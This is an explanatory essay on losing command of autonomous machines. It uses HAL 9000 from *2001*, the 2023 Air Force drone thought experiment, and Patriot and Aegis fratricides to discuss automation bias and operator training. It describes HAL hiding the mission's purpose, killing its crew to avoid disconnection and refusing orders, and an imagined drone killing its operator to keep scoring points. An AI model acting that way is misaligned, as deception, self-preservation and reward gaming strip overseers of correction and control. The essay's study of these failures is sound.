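# Commanding autonomous machines: the HAL 9000 problem and the training of operators

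## What the HAL 9000 problem is

The HAL 9000 problem is a failure of command in which an autonomous machine with authority over a task acts against its operators' intent, and they cannot understand, correct or replace it in time. The name comes from the shipboard computer in Stanley Kubrick's 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The phrase has no settled definition. Some writers on military robots use HAL to mean an evil superintelligence, others to mean a weapon with more autonomy than its owners can manage. The working definition above leaves out the machine's motives because operators who lose control face much the same trouble whether the cause is a scheme, a software fault or a badly written order.

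Armed forces have the most at stake because they give machines weapons, but anyone who oversees an autopilot faces a similar problem. Someone has to know what the machine is doing, give it orders that it will carry out as meant, and take over when it errs. The crew in *2001* fail at all three tasks, and the plot is simple enough to show where they go wrong.

### How the crew of Discovery lose command

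The spacecraft Discovery One is on its way to Jupiter with five men aboard. Three are hibernating, while Dave Bowman, the mission commander, and Frank Poole stay awake. HAL runs nearly everything. In a television interview that Filmsite's *2001* transcribes, HAL describes the 9000 series as "foolproof and incapable of error", and the two men behave as if this were true. When HAL announces a forced checkmate in a game of chess but names one of the moves wrongly, Poole looks at the board for a moment and resigns.

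Then HAL reports that a unit in the antenna system, the ship's link to Earth, will fail within 72 hours. Bowman gets permission from Mission Control, goes out in a small pod and swaps the unit for a spare. He tests the old one and finds nothing wrong with it. HAL suggests putting it back and letting it fail, which would briefly cut off communication. Mission Control reports that a twin 9000 on Earth, working from the same data, finds HAL in error, though the controllers add that they hardly believe this. HAL blames human error, which it says caused every such discrepancy in the past.

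The astronauts therefore have contradictory reports from two computers of the same make, and no other evidence. They shut themselves in a pod to talk. They order HAL to rotate it, and when HAL does not respond, they conclude that it cannot hear them, but HAL is reading their lips through the window. They agree that if the unit does not fail, they will have to disconnect HAL. Poole remarks that HAL controls every aspect of the ship's operations. Bowman thinks they would need to cut the higher functions without disturbing the automatic ones, and then work out how to hand the mission over to computers on the ground. As far as he knows, nobody has ever disconnected a 9000, so they have to devise the shutdown procedure themselves when they already need it.

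Poole goes out to reinstall the unit, and HAL uses his pod to kill him. Bowman hurries after him in another pod and forgets his helmet. While he is outside, HAL switches off life support for the three sleeping crew members. It then refuses Bowman's order to let him back in, saying he would endanger the mission. Bowman opens an emergency airlock with the pod's mechanical arms, blows off the pod's door and crosses the gap without a helmet. He reaches HAL's core and pulls out its modules one at a time. A recorded message then plays, and he learns for the first time what the mission was for. Whether a machine should ever be able to refuse an order is a real question in the design of autonomous systems.

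Nobody in the film explains why HAL does this, but Clarke blamed its orders, both in the novel that accompanied the film and more fully in the sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982). HAL's makers had built it for "the accurate processing of information without distortion or concealment". Officials then ordered it to hide from Bowman and Poole the reason for the voyage, an alien object found on the Moon. HAL could obey both instructions only if there was no crew left to deceive. According to the LitCharts study guide to the novel *2001*, the strain of concealment first led HAL into errors, and the threat of disconnection then drove it to attack.

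In a 1969 interview quoted in The Take's *Why Does HAL Breakdown and Become Hostile to Humans in “2001”?*, Kubrick instead attributed the breakdown to HAL's inability to accept evidence that it was fallible. The two explanations call for different safeguards, neither of which Discovery had. On Clarke's account, someone should have compared the orders before launch and noticed that they conflicted, while on Kubrick's, the crew needed a way to overrule a machine that insists it is correct.

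Without the alien object and the murders, the plot still contains five faults that an ordinary machine could share:

- Its orders conflict. HAL had to report accurately and also to conceal, and nobody had told it which duty came first.
- Its operators do not know its purpose. Bowman and Poole could not predict what HAL would do to protect a mission whose aim they had never heard.
- No independent check is within reach. The twin computer did contradict HAL, but it was on Earth and its own controllers doubted it. The only test on offer was HAL's idea, and it put a man outside the ship beside a pod that HAL could steer.
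- Nobody has rehearsed a manual fallback.
- Essential functions are under the machine's sole control. HAL ran the doors, the pods and the life support, so switching it off put at risk the people whom the switch was meant to save.

HAL's reports on its own health could not replace the missing check, because a machine with faulty judgement uses that same judgement to assess itself. A line reproduced with *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (Dennett, 2020) likens HAL to a neurotic who cannot observe his own symptoms and would deny his mistakes.

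### The basic terms, with one drone

Suppose an air base uses a drone to patrol its fence at night. An officer decides that the drone will cover the northern side until dawn, photograph anyone who comes near and stay inside the boundary. The officer is exercising command, which means deciding what is to be done and within which limits, and answering for it. A sergeant follows the drone on a screen and turns it back when the wind pushes it towards a road. This is control, which means watching how an order is carried out and correcting any deviation.

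Soldiers tend to treat "command" and "control" as a single idea. LeBlanc distinguishes them in *Artificial Intelligence*, a Canadian Forces College student paper from about 2001 that begins with HAL. He follows the researchers Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann, who define command as a creative act of human will and control as the structures and procedures a commander uses to manage risk. Pigeau and McCann assumed that machines would be confined to control, but LeBlanc expected them to take on command in time. The distinction helps explain what happens on Discovery, where nobody appoints HAL commander but its makers give it so much control that it gains command as well.

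If the drone flies the same six waypoints every night, it is automated, because it carries out a task by fixed rules. If it detects movement and works out its own route to get a better view, it has some autonomy, because it chooses its own actions towards a goal, within limits set for it. Galdorisi (2016), in *Designing Autonomous Systems for Warfighters*, draws much the same distinction from a Pentagon planning document, which contrasts systems that follow preprogrammed directions with systems that direct themselves towards a goal. Many real machines do both in one flight.

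Now suppose the manufacturer trained the drone's recognition software on thousands of pictures of people and animals. The drone is then a learning machine, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on data and can change when it is retrained or updated. A sergeant who knew in February that the drone would report a crawling man may be wrong about that in March, after an update, even though the drone looks the same.

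The remaining distinction matters most once the base arms the drone. With a person in the loop, the drone finds a target and waits for approval. With a person on the loop, it announces that it is about to fire and does so unless somebody stops it. The sergeant may have the same screen in both cases, but if he looks away for ten seconds, only the second drone will fire. A 2012 Pentagon directive, which Galdorisi quotes, counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Such weapons are older than the public argument about them. Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, points out that navies have long used anti-missile systems that fit the description, such as the Phalanx.

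The sergeant exercises supervisory control when he oversees four drones and intervenes only when one of them needs it. His mental model is his understanding of what the drone senses, what it aims at and where it fails. His trust is calibrated if he relies on the drone as much as its reliability in tonight's fog warrants. Automation bias means following a machine's advice, or its lack of an alert, against other available information. The sergeant shows it if another camera shows a man at the fence and he still assumes the fence is clear because the drone has raised no alert. If the armed drone fires on a friendly patrol by mistake, the result is fratricide. An officer practises mission command by stating the purpose and limits of the patrol and leaving the method to subordinates.

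Human-machine teaming means arranging work so that people and autonomous machines depend on each other to complete a task. The Atlantic Council's *How modern militaries are leveraging AI* (2023) divides such a team into humans, machines, their interactions and the interfaces they use. It also counts software without a body as a teammate, so HAL would qualify.

### What military writers have made of HAL

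Galdorisi, a retired naval aviator who was then working on technology forecasts at a US Navy centre, makes the fullest military use of the story. His argument starts with labour costs. The Air Force estimated that one Predator drone needed about 168 people to operate it, and the larger Global Hawk 300. One Predator could record enough video in a day to occupy nineteen analysts. A force with a flat budget cannot keep assigning several people to every "unmanned" vehicle, so the Pentagon wants machines that need less supervision. Galdorisi uses HAL to illustrate the "dark side" of relying on such machines. He asks whether commanders, who want machines that decide faster than the enemy can, are ready for machines that also decide faster than they do.

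He did not expect a real HAL, and wrote in 2016 that few people did. He worried that armed forces would build the vehicle first and try to add human control afterwards. He argues that designers should settle the division of work at the outset, and that a drone should present the arguments for and against a shot before its operator decides. Otherwise, he says, fear of "HAL-like" machines will make the whole enterprise fail. His warning about late design is persuasive, but the evidence for his preferred balance is weaker, since he infers what soldiers want partly from reports that car drivers would rather keep some control. He also says very little about the operator. A list of pros and cons helps only operators who have time to read it and know enough to doubt it, and Bowman and Poole had been given every reason to trust HAL.

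Lieutenant Colonel Anthony Cruz's *The robot general* (*Armed Forces Journal*, 2011) uses HAL to argue the opposite, treating evil computers in films as a cultural bias that the US Army should get past. Cruz was writing just after IBM's Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and he imagined a successor serving as a commander's executive officer, sorting battlefield data and recommending actions in conversation. He has a fair point about double standards, since drones with human operators have also killed civilians by accident. But the distrust is partly justified. Cruz himself reports that Watson won only 71 percent of its warm-up matches, and a commander would need to know which of such a system's answers were wrong.

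Konaev argues in *We Don't Serve Their Kind Here* that, across science fiction, people trust intelligent machines only as long as people stay in charge. The machine may be faster and cleverer, but a human sets its goals. Once that inequality of power breaks down, people stop trusting the machine and disaster usually follows. Konaev finds this awkward for military planners, because research on human teams tends to show that large inequalities of power damage trust and performance. What makes a good squad may therefore be a poor guide to what makes a good human-machine team. She also notes that a machine can turn on people without becoming conscious. In her reading, HAL is "just following orders" because it follows its faulty programming.

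*2001* fits Konaev's general rule less well than it seems to. Bowman and Poole had given HAL control of every function of the ship before the story began, and they went on trusting it for months. In research that Konaev cites, users also often start with high trust in intelligent software, and they tend to accept its solutions without question as its reasoning gets harder to untangle. This unquestioning trust is worse for an operator than the breakdown of trust that she takes from fiction, because nothing prompts him to check the software's work.

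### The drone that "killed" its operator

In June 2023, *The Guardian* reported that an AI-controlled drone had killed its own operator in a US Air Force simulation. Wood traces the story to Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. According to Hamilton, the drone had orders to destroy air defences and earned points for each one it destroyed. A human operator could forbid an attack and so deprive it of points, and the drone killed the operator. When told not to kill the operator, it destroyed the control tower that relayed the operator's commands.

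None of this happened, even in a simulation. An Air Force spokesperson denied running any such simulation, and Hamilton corrected himself, saying he had been describing a thought experiment. He added that nobody would need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible. The story is therefore not evidence of how often machines do such things, or of whether that drone would have. It does clearly describe a faulty order, one that rewarded destroying targets and put no value on obeying a veto. Critics of autonomous weapons took the story as proof that human control is necessary, but as Wood observes, the imaginary drone was already under human control. Its operator had a veto, and the reward for destroying targets gave the drone a reason to get rid of it.

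More broadly, Wood argues that even a true report would have been a poor reason to abandon the project, because engineers test weapons to find this kind of behaviour. If every embarrassing result brings calls for a halt, developers will learn to hide results. Wood is probably right about incentives, but the argument relies heavily on the tests, and Wood concedes that testing a military system is never really finished.

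### What the fiction distorts

According to Wood's summary, the 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires that operators can understand the system, that it gives them feedback and that there are clear procedures for turning it on and off. Discovery's crew could not understand HAL and had no clear procedures for turning it on and off, and the feedback they got came from HAL itself. Kubrick and Clarke were therefore largely right about the arrangements around the machine.

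Films like *2001: A Space Odyssey* are less helpful in showing what an ordinary failure looks like. The American Film Institute ranks HAL thirteenth among the greatest film villains. Because viewers see HAL as a villain, they ask what it wants and hardly notice that the crew had no drill for losing it. Konaev cites survey research which found that people who watch more films and television about killer robots are more opposed to autonomous weapons. This is only a correlation, since people who are already uneasy may like such films, but most of the public gets its ideas about these machines mainly from film and television.

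The film also gives its operators unusual advantages. They are rested, they have one machine to worry about, and they have up to three days to discuss one doubtful component. Confusion and haste play almost no part until Poole is dead. The Patriot missile crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 had far less time. Neither those accidents nor the F-22 failures of February 2007 involved a machine trying to do harm. In Wood's account, six F-22 fighters crossing the Pacific lost their navigation, their fuel systems and part of their communications at the international date line, apparently because some code could not handle the change of date, though the pilots got home.

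An early draft of *2001* came closer to this kind of problem. The computer, then called Athena, won't let Bowman leave the ship to recover a drifting antenna because "Directive 15" forbids leaving the ship unattended. Athena is following a sensible rule that somebody wrote without thinking of this case, not keeping a secret or trying to survive. Bowman has to stop and change the program while the antenna drifts further away.

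## Accidents with automated weapons and ships, and what caused them

The Patriot missile system that the US Army used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq had the same weakness as Athena's Directive 15. Engineers had given its computer reasonable rules for recognising an enemy missile, but those rules did not suit a sky full of friendly aircraft. Patriot shot down a British Tornado on 22 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen in all. Military boards investigated both shootdowns, and their findings sometimes differ from those of an Army psychologist who had warned of such accidents eleven years earlier.

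### An automatic mode built for nuclear war

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers, and it can operate in two modes. In both, the computer tracks and classifies whatever the radar detects. In semi-automatic mode the operator is "in the loop", meaning that he must authorize firing. In automatic mode he is "on the loop", meaning that the system fires unless he stops it. The crew can switch modes by changing one setting.

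In *Patriot Wars*, the psychologist Hawley (2017) traces the logic of Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, citing an engineer at Patriot's main contractor. Safeguard was the first operational American defence against ballistic missiles, and the Army deployed it briefly in the 1970s. It had to meet the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Once somebody gave permission to engage, its computer more or less ran the battle alone. Hawley considers that a reasonable design for a war in which commanders would have accepted almost any risk. But Patriot works at lower altitudes, where it is much easier to mistake one kind of object for another. He calls Patriot's engagement logic "brittle", meaning that it handles unusual or ambiguous cases badly. The automatic mode was also close to all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence a decision.

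When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. Upgrades from 1988 onwards let Patriot engage short-range ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to work through each step, so crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds during the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley says the Army left the war "very full of itself". However, according to the Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, congressional investigators found in 1992 that the strongest evidence supported only about nine percent of the reported intercepts. There were also stories of Patriot nearly engaging friendly aircraft, but no aircraft had been lost that way, and the Army came to rely on automatic mode.

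### The Tornado

Shortly before three in the morning local time on 23 March 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning from Iraq to their base in Kuwait. The second had just begun its descent when a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol on their screen indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, was heading straight at them.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises a British board of inquiry's findings. Patriot's computer recognises anti-radiation missiles partly by their flight path. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many types of these missiles available around the world, and a descending Tornado met them. The board thought the programmers should have used much tighter criteria, based on the threat from Iraq.

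The other test was identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a ground station sends a coded signal and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies automatically. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure, and did not reply. The cockpit gave no warning. The board found no firm evidence that the transponder had replied to anybody during the mission. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted form of IFF, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which may have made it harder to get the codes. The battery's crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they had no wider picture of which aircraft were flying nearby.

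They had about a minute to decide. They fired, and the missile killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

The Ministry of Defence states that Patriot's crew launched the missile, not its computer. Having a person in the loop made no difference, because the crew had little except the computer's classification to help them judge whether that classification was right. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Waiting could have killed them if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, but the board believed that if they had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it.

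US Central Command, which ran the war, was less critical of the rules than the British board was. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports Central Command's conclusion that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The British board agreed that the crew had obeyed the rules, but it listed the rules themselves among the causes.

### The F/A-18

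After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders apparently wanted targets checked again before the system fired. Hawley reports that they kept the automatic mode but had the batteries put their launchers on standby. The computer could still select targets, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, two F/A-18s were near Karbala, in central Iraq, on their way back to the carrier Kitty Hawk when Patriot reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. In *Machine Failing* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding explains more specifically that Patriot radars that stood close together and followed the same aircraft could produce "ghost tracks" of missiles. At battalion headquarters, the tactical director gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning to prepare for a shot. But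 the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher engaged the track at once. Hawley thinks the director either did not know about the automatic mode or forgot it in the rush.

The interceptor switched on its own seeker as it approached the supposed target. There was no ballistic missile to find, and the seeker locked on to Lieutenant Nathan White's F/A-18.

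Central Command's account differs from Hawley's. Its summary, as described in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), does not mention a misunderstood order. According to the summary, operators at two batteries and the command centre all mistook the aircraft for a missile and grew more confident as their reports agreed, and the centre then ordered two missiles launched. The two accounts may be compatible, since Hawley himself says that the order to make ready was "tantamount to an order to engage". But they suggest different remedies, because in Hawley's account the director needed to know which mode his batteries were in, while in Central Command's everybody needed better evidence about the track.

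The agreement between the batteries was also weaker evidence than it seemed. If their radars were interfering with each other, that interference could have caused both reports.

Accounts also differ on discipline. Hawley says that an Army board recommended reprimanding the director for failing to abort the missile in flight, while a Central Command spokeswoman told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley thought the reprimand unfair because the board was judging with hindsight and the crews had done what their training and their commanders encouraged.

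The standby rule was a safeguard, but it made this accident possible because an order that sounded like preparation had the effect of an order to fire. *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), by the same psychologist, describes Weapon Safe, a setting that later replaced the rule and requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement. In the immediate aftermath in 2003, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, withdrew the batteries' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. This more or less took Patriot out of the war, because there is often no time to ask permission before a ballistic missile hits.

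### The warning of 1992

In 1992 Hawley was working on automated command and control at Fort Bliss in Texas, then the home of the Army's air defence school. He read the existing research on people and automation, compared it with what he knew of Patriot, and concluded that the Army would run into trouble if it kept relying on automatic mode. He raised this with the developers of the system and its training, but "got nowhere". He then wrote a paper to focus the discussion. It stayed unpublished, the project ended later that year, and he moved on to other work.

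He attributes the neglect mainly to complacency after the Gulf War. The Army believed that Patriot was reliable, and it shared the common belief that a more automated system needs operators with less expertise. It therefore used less experienced crews and trained them less, while giving more of the work to the computer. It probably did not help that the warning came from a researcher on a temporary project, who could advise the people in charge of Patriot but not overrule them.

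After the shootdowns, a senior member of the Army's investigating team told him that the old paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". This is hard to check from the published record, because *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) is a later version that discusses the 2003 accidents, so it cannot show how exact the original was. It argues in fairly general terms that automation turns operators into supervisors, who then tend to lose track of the situation and lose their skills.

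The Army had plenty of other evidence, though. The Arms Control Association quotes a military spokesperson confirming that Patriot had targeted friendly aircraft twice in a field evaluation in March 2000 and had carried out simulated engagements of friendly forces in an exercise in April 2002. Ding, drawing on the weapons analyst Paul Scharre, adds that operational tests had revealed the danger of mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, and that the Army neither corrected the problem nor taught operators about it. IFF had also performed badly in many training exercises. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, said it was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

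### Why a good detector can still raise mostly false alarms

The crews also faced a statistical problem that alertness could not have removed. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition sorties, or aircraft flights, and nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles in the thirty days of the campaign. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* gives the same figures. The Board put the ratio of friends to enemies at 4,000 to 1, though its counts give about 4,600 to 1.

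Suppose that Patriot detects every real missile and misreads only one friendly sortie in a thousand as a missile. The Board's public summary contains no such error rate, so the one in a thousand is purely an assumption. It gives:

- false missile tracks: 41,000 × 0.001 = 41
- real missile tracks: 9 × 1 = 9
- chance that an alarm is right: 9 ÷ (9 + 41) = 0.18, or 18%

A computer that handles 99.9% of friendly flights correctly would therefore be wrong in 82% of its alarms. Statisticians call this a base-rate effect. What an alarm is worth depends on how common the dangerous thing is, and not only on how good the detector is. With 41,000 sorties and nine missiles, the error rate has to be extremely low before an operator can take an alarm at face value:

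| Friendly sorties misread as missiles | False tracks | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 4 | 69% |
| 1 in 100,000 | fewer than 1 | 96% |

The same computer's alarms would be much more reliable in a war with more enemy missiles and fewer friendly sorties. If an enemy fired 200 missiles while 1,000 friendly sorties were in the air, an error rate of one in a thousand would produce one false track and 200 real ones, so 99.5% of alarms would be correct. The Defense Science Board similarly found that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks but were poorly suited to Iraq in 2003.

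When an alarm has only an 18% chance of being right, a crew needs a second piece of evidence, but should not ignore the alarm. Suppose a further check confirms 90% of real missiles and wrongly confirms 10% of friendly aircraft. It would confirm about eight of the nine missiles and about four of the 41 false tracks, so the chance that a confirmed alarm is right would rise to 66%. This works only if the check goes wrong for different reasons from the first detector. A second radar that suffers from the same interference would confirm the false tracks along with the real ones and leave the chance near 18%, as may well have happened near Karbala.

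The example simplifies the war by giving each sortie a single chance to cause a false alarm. In the war, about sixty batteries could each have observed an aircraft many times. The Defense Science Board thought that there could have been millions of observations, so that even a tiny probability of error could be enough to cause a fratricide.

US Patriot units made eleven engagements in the war, and two of these (18%) hit friendly aircraft. The 18% in the invented example is the share of alarms that were right, not the share of engagements that were wrong. The difference could mean that the true error rate was much lower than the example's one in a thousand, or that crews and procedures stopped most false tracks before anyone fired. The published figures don't show which explanation is correct. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, so even a very low error rate per sortie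 can lead to friendly aircraft being hit.

### Three accidents at sea

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The cruiser was in Iranian waters in the Strait of Hormuz, investigating reports of attacks on merchant ships. It carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks and classifies aircraft and matches weapons to targets. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and fired two missiles about four minutes after it appeared on radar.

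The Navy's Fogarty report found that Aegis had correctly shown the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending as it approached. Ding recounts that investigators blamed stress and "scenario fulfillment", which means fitting the evidence to an attack that one already expects. He puts more weight on the display, which showed altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings in their heads, on scratch pads or with a calculator. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the developer RCA who had served on ships with earlier versions of the system, asked for an indicator of altitude change in the 1970s and recalls ending up screaming at his boss about it.

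Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway later offered another possible reason for the mistake. In her reconstruction, Aegis automatically changed the airliner's track number. By the time the crew looked up the old number, the computer had reassigned it to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. If so, the crew may have read accurate data about the wrong aircraft.

On 21 August 2017, off Singapore and Malaysia, the captain of the destroyer John S. McCain switched its computerised steering system to backup mode. He had got used to this mode partly because he did not understand some of the automated functions. Backup mode removed built-in safeguards and allowed crew in different parts of the ship to take over the steering, and they lost track of which station controlled which propeller. About an hour later the ship turned hard to port and hit the oil tanker Alnic MC, killing ten sailors.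 The Navy initially blamed the crew and later dismissed the ship's top officers. The National Transportation Safety Board, whose report Ding quotes, concluded that the design of the touch-screen controls had made the crew's errors more likely. It also found that the people on the bridge were "acutely fatigued".

Early on 22 December 2024 the cruiser Gettysburg, another Aegis ship, fired missiles at two F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Houthi forces in Yemen had been launching drones and cruise missiles at the carrier's group, and the cruiser's crew mistook the first jet for one of these cruise missiles. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives a detailed account. The first jet's two-man crew watched the cruiser's missile turn towards them and ejected before it struck. About a minute later the crew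 of the second jet saw another missile coming. The pilot hit the afterburners, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet.

IFF and Link 16, the data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had both been failing intermittently on the Gettysburg. The people on watch did not know that IFF was down. The ship had reduced its radar coverage until shortly before the shots so that a helicopter could land, and the radar aircraft overhead also had problems. During the engagement the crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The Gettysburg directed air defence for the whole group, yet it had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and took no part in planning that day's attack on the Houthis.

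The Navy's explanation is mostly about people. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites too little joint training, cohesion and "forceful backup", a naval term for speaking up when a colleague or superior is making a mistake. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that investigators put most of the blame on the captain but also faulted crew up and down the chain of command for relying too much on the ship's technology.

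### Competing explanations

People tend to first blame whoever fired the weapon or steered the ship, and they can be just as hasty in blaming the machine. When the US Air Force lost three F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026, commentators soon blamed AI, but later reports pointed to a Kuwaiti fighter pilot.

Operator error explains the Gettysburg case better than it explains the others. The Navy's investigators concluded that the captain's decision was wrong given all the information available to him, and his crew missed several chances to stop the shooting. But the investigators also described him as constrained by earlier decisions, some of them beyond his control. The Vincennes crew also made a clear mistake when they reported the opposite of what Aegis showed, but calling something an error does not explain why competent people made it. After the John S. McCain collision, the Navy surveyed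 other crews and found that they "overwhelmingly" preferred mechanical controls to the kind used on that ship, which suggests that the main trouble was not one careless crew. Operator error explains the Patriot case least well, because both the British board and Central Command found that the crew that fired on the Tornado had followed its rules.

The sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents focuses on the system rather than the operator. It holds that accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex, meaning that their parts interact in ways nobody expects, and tightly coupled, meaning that one fault leads to the next before anyone can step in. The loss of the F/A-18 is the best example of these cases. A radar produced a false track, a standby rule changed the effect of an order, and a seeker found an aircraft where there should have been a missile. Any one of these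 might have been harmless alone. Dotterway's account of the track numbers on the Vincennes also fits the theory.

The theory explains the Tornado shootdown less well, because testers already knew that Patriot could misclassify an aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. Hawley calls the Patriot accidents "normal" in Perrow's sense but also says specialists had foreseen them. He reconciles the two by saying that his field can predict the kinds of error but not when or how often they will occur. That seems right, but it justifies less fatalism than the word "unavoidable" suggests, because an army that knows what kind of error to expect can at least make that error rarer, as Weapon Safe was meant to do.

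A more hopeful school studies what its members call high-reliability organisations, such as nuclear submarines and the flight decks of aircraft carriers. These run dangerous technology with few accidents, and researchers credit habits such as deferring to experienced operators and learning from small failures. This school sees an accident as a sign of weak safety practice. Hawley argues that Patriot units did not meet the standard of a high-reliability organisation in 2003 and still did not in 2017. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis to show that organisations can use similar technology in very different ways.

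The Gettysburg is strong evidence for this explanation, and it counts against holding up the Navy as the model. Its crew had faulty equipment, but they also failed to report the faults properly, and the ship had hardly worked with the aircraft it was supposed to protect. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) traces a few minutes of mistakes to a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. Fatigue and poor training on the John S. McCain also support this explanation, but that collision raises a problem for the theory too. Researchers in this school count it as a strength when experienced operators work around official procedures, yet the McCain's captain made an accident more likely when he worked around the automated mode.

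Ding objects that all of these explanations cover only what happens once a system is in service, although contractors and procurement officials may have made the important mistakes years earlier. The Pentagon has usually bought software by the waterfall method, in which officials fix the requirements, then a contractor designs, builds and tests the system in that order. Operators try it near the end, when basic changes are slow and expensive. According to Jaffe, during the development of Aegis the Navy gave its comments on a requirements document in a single meeting of a few hours.

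According to Ding, this causes accidents by making displays hard to read under stress, keeping designers from learning how crews will really use the system, and leaving known faults in place because it is too late to redesign anything. He gives an example from the Gulf War, when a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The battery's computer had run so long without a restart that its timing had become inaccurate. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect anyone to run the computer for that long.

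The John S. McCain collision is his strongest case. The Navy modernised the steering controls without consulting its own specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. Crews had already been disabling the touch screens to avoid turning the rudder by accident. The Vincennes case also supports his argument if the missing altitude indicator caused the confusion, but nobody has proved that it did.

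Ding's reading of the Patriot cases is less convincing. He treats problems with IFF as central and traces them to the way the Army and its contractor Raytheon developed the software. In the Tornado's case, though, the Ministry of Defence found that the battery's encrypted IFF equipment was working and the fault was in the aircraft. The overly broad criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles would support his argument better, because people who knew which missiles Iraq had could have narrowed the criteria. Ding also doubts that more experienced operators could have reduced the danger much, since they had so little time and information. But the British board thought a crew with a better picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

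Ding's evidence also has a selection problem. The three accidents he examines are all American, and they cannot show how many systems developed by the same method never had an accident. He offers one contrasting case, the software that planned flights during the evacuation of Kabul in 2021. Kessel Run, the Air Force's own software team, had built it in short cycles with constant comments from users. When the number of flights outgrew what the program could handle, the team made several repairs within twelve hours. This is good evidence that close contact with users speeds up repairs but, as Ding partly concedes, weaker evidence about weapons, because the evacuation lasted 17 days and a planning error was more likely to send an aircraft to the wrong airport than to destroy it.

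The Gettysburg case, which he does not discuss, only partly supports his argument. Navy officers told The War Zone and other reporters that the IFF problem affected other ships too, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown on correcting faults in Aegis. If crews and programmers had been in contact earlier and worked together better, they might have found those faults before a crew fired on its own aircraft. But a software update could not have made up for the 38 days the cruiser spent away from the group, and an ordinary report would have been enough to tell the people on watch that IFF was down.

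## Why people fail when they supervise automation

The Gettysburg's crew had equipment that kept failing, but people also have trouble with equipment that almost never fails, because they are bad at watching it. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the classic explanation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants but includes some examples from aircraft cockpits.

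Bainbridge's argument starts with the designer, who considers operators unreliable and automates as much of their work as he can. The operator keeps the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and must now also check that the machine works and take over when it does not. He usually has to take over because something unusual has happened, so he needs more skill than someone who runs the process by hand every day, but he has less because he hardly ever runs it. He gets even less practice as the machine becomes more reliable, and she concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

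An operator who supervises automation can fail in five ways. He may stop paying attention, lose track of the situation, defer to the machine, mistake its mode, or lose his manual skill. Several of these failures often happen together, but each leaves different signs.

### Loss of vigilance

Even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Bainbridge took this limit from vigilance studies that Mackworth published in 1950, and inferred that no human can reliably monitor a machine for rare faults. An automatic alarm has to do it, but then somebody must notice when the alarm stops working, which is an even duller job. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much either, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

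Leaving the operator some of the work may help. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes an experiment with a simulated weapon release. Under partial automation, the computer located and identified the target, and the pilot made the final decision to fire. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. This supports the idea that people watch better when they have something to do, though a simulator result is only weak evidence of how well operators watch in the last hour of a night shift.

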